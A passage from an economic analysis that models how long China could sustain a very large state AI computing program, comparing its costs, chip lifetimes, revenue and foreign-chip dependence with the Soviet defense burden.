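| 4 | 400 billion | 400 billion | 400 billion |
| 6 | 400 billion | 600 billion | 600 billion |
| 10 | 400 billion | 600 billion | 1,000 billion |
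| 20 | 400 billion | 600 billion | 2,000 billion |

Computing power keeps growing even when the value of the stock does not, because newer chips are better. If a yuan buys twice as much computing power every two years, a stock of chips with four-year lives has about 2.6 times the computing power of the latest year's purchases, and a stock with six-year lives has about 3 times. Keeping chips for six years instead of four therefore raises the value of the stock by half but its computing power by only 17 percent.

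A pause in buying does much more damage to an AI program than to an army. A state that buys no chips for two years loses half its chips and a third of its computing power if chips last four years, or a third of its chips and a seventh of its computing power if they last six. An army whose weapons last twenty years loses a tenth of them over the same period. When Soviet arms purchases levelled off after 1975, the country was still adding new weapons to older ones that worked. A state can't rely on past purchases in this way to sustain an AI program, so short chip lives make the program more vulnerable to any financial or political crisis.

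A chip's useful life depends on how easily its owner can get a better one. *警惕算力泡沫* puts the interval between chip generations at twelve months and suggests that equipment might lose its value in less than two years. At that rate, the stock in the example would never exceed 200 billion yuan. 郭, however, reports that some of the best chips keep 70 percent of their original price after five years. Both can be true in a country with a surplus of second-rate chips and a shortage of the best ones.

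Even four to six years may be too short to recover the investment. According to 郭, clusters of 10,000 chips in China typically need six to eight years to earn back their cost. The building and power supply can serve a second generation of chips, but the owner has to buy those chips before the first generation has paid for itself.

### How revenue would change the burden

The Soviet Union earned some money from arms exports, but most of its weapons brought in nothing. An AI program can earn money from customers and make other work more productive. Its net burden is its cost minus these gains.

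Let *b* be annual spending as a share of GDP, *L* the life of the chips in years, and *r* the annual gain per yuan of chips in use, after electricity and staff costs. In the steady state, the chips in use are worth *bL* and return *rbL* a year, so the net burden is *b*(1 − *rL*). The table shows this burden for a program of 15 percent of GDP, leaving out interest, economic growth and the cost of buildings.

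| Annual gain on chips in use | Net burden, four-year life | Net burden, six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 5% | 12% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 15% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 3% | a gain of 3% |
| 25% | 0% | a gain of 7.5% |

Much of this is lost when chips sit idle. Suppose a four-year chip would return 25 percent a year in constant use, enough to remove the burden entirely. At 36.8 percent use, it would return about 9 percent, leaving a net burden of 9.5 percent of GDP.

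The burden on the state also depends on who receives the gain. With four-year chips and a return of 10 percent, the country gets back 6 percent of GDP. But if the state collects only a quarter of that in taxes and the rest stays with companies and consumers, the treasury recovers 1.5 percent of GDP and still has to fund 13.5 percent. The Soviet state owned the enterprises and could take their profits directly. A government that leaves AI to private companies gives up some of that revenue, though it probably gets better products.

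There is good evidence that Chinese customers will pay for AI. 吕 (2026) reports in *WAIC观察｜模型越大算力越紧，国产AI集体死磕“利用率”* that annual recurring revenue at Zhipu, a model developer, had reached $1 billion by July 2026, about fifteen times its level at the start of the year. Moonshot, a competitor, stopped accepting new subscribers that month because its chips could not handle the demand. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services grew 130 percent in the first half of the year, according to 郭.

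These are fast-growing sales, not profits. Zhipu's $1 billion is about 7 billion yuan, less than 1 percent of the 800 billion yuan a year that the planning agency expects companies and others to invest. Zhipu is only one seller, but negative cash flow at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also suggests that spending is well ahead of income. Sinnet, a data center company, installed a record 26,000 racks in 2025 and lost 759 million yuan, according to *警惕算力泡沫*.

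Returns would probably fall as the program grew. Companies already fund the projects that look most profitable, so a state that wanted to spend many times more would have to fund less promising ones. The half-empty local centers are an early sign of falling returns. Revenue could do more than anything else to prolong an AI program, because a program that pays for itself requires no sacrifice. But the evidence that a program could pay for itself is much stronger for one near today's size than for one of 15 percent of GDP.

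### Dependence on foreign chips

The Soviet Union made nearly all of its own weapons, but China cannot yet make enough advanced chips, and the United States restricts what it can buy. Huxiu (虎嗅网) estimates that SMIC's most advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for domestic AI chips is at least 4.2 million.

At that rate of production, the stock of chips from those lines would level off at about 10 million if chips lasted four years and 16 million if they lasted six, however much money the state had. A Soviet-sized budget would be about thirty times what China was expected to spend in 2025. For years, most of the extra money would raise prices or pay for buildings without good chips to put in them.

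Chinese companies get around the shortage partly by renting computing power abroad. A Chinese engineer can use chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing them, and current American rules do not forbid this, though 虎嗅网 says the loophole is narrowing. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity Chinese companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. They put China's domestic capacity at over 24 gigawatts. Foreign governments could cut off access to the rented chips overnight, while chips already in China would keep working until they wore out.

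China can make do with domestic chips, but doing so is expensive. 金融界's *国家发改委：十五五算力网将新增直接投资4万亿，人工智能相关行业保持30%以上的高增长* (2026) reports that China opened its first cluster of 100,000 domestic chips in the first half of 2026. 郭 explains that Chinese designers compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which takes several times as much floor space and correspondingly more electricity. China has an advantage here because it can build data centers quickly and has few of the power shortages that delay American ones.

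In the long run, the restrictions might help Chinese chipmakers. SMIC has more orders than it can fill, so it can gain the production experience that Soviet plants lacked. Schaefer regards chip development as an engineering problem and doubts that the government can do much more to speed it up. For the next several years, dependence on foreign chips shortens the time China could sustain a very large program. Whether it still does in twenty years depends on how quickly Chinese factories improve.

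### A rival whose spending grows faster

In the arms-race model, a state can keep its burden from rising only if its rival's spending grows no faster than the state's own economy. American technology companies have recently raised their capital spending far faster than any economy can grow.

Suppose China wanted to keep its AI spending at a constant fraction of a rival's, and the rival's spending grew by 10 percent a year after inflation. If the Chinese economy grew by 4 percent a year, the share of its GDP spent on AI would rise by nearly 6 percent a year. A share that started at 1 percent would reach 1.8 percent after ten years and 3.1 percent after twenty. If the rival's spending grew by 30 percent a year instead, the share would rise from 1 percent to the level of the Soviet defense burden in about twelve years.

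China would also start from behind. 郭 puts the American share of the world's computing power at 68.9 percent at the end of 2025 and China's at 14.5 percent, nearly a fivefold difference. Everlyn and colleagues find a much smaller gap in the electrical capacity of data centers, 56 gigawatts to 24. The two measures probably differ because American data centers have more of the newest chips, so adding 32 gigawatts would probably not be enough for China to catch up.

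American AI spending has limits too. If it grew by 10 percent a year from 2.4 percent of GDP, and the economy grew by 2.5 percent, its share would reach almost 10 percent after twenty years. American companies would stop raising their spending long before then if customers did not pay enough, and the pressure on China would ease. Following also costs China less than leading, since it can learn from models that others have paid to develop. Harrison doubts that the minimum a state needs for deterrence is ever very definite, and the same doubt applies to the minimum it needs in AI.

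A faster-growing rival would still shorten a program's life if the leadership insisted on keeping up. If a government started by spending 5 percent of GDP on AI and tried to match 10 percent annual growth in its rival's spending, its AI spending would reach the Soviet defense share in about twenty years and would still be rising. A government willing to stay somewhat behind could probably hold its AI spending at a moderate share of output for decades.
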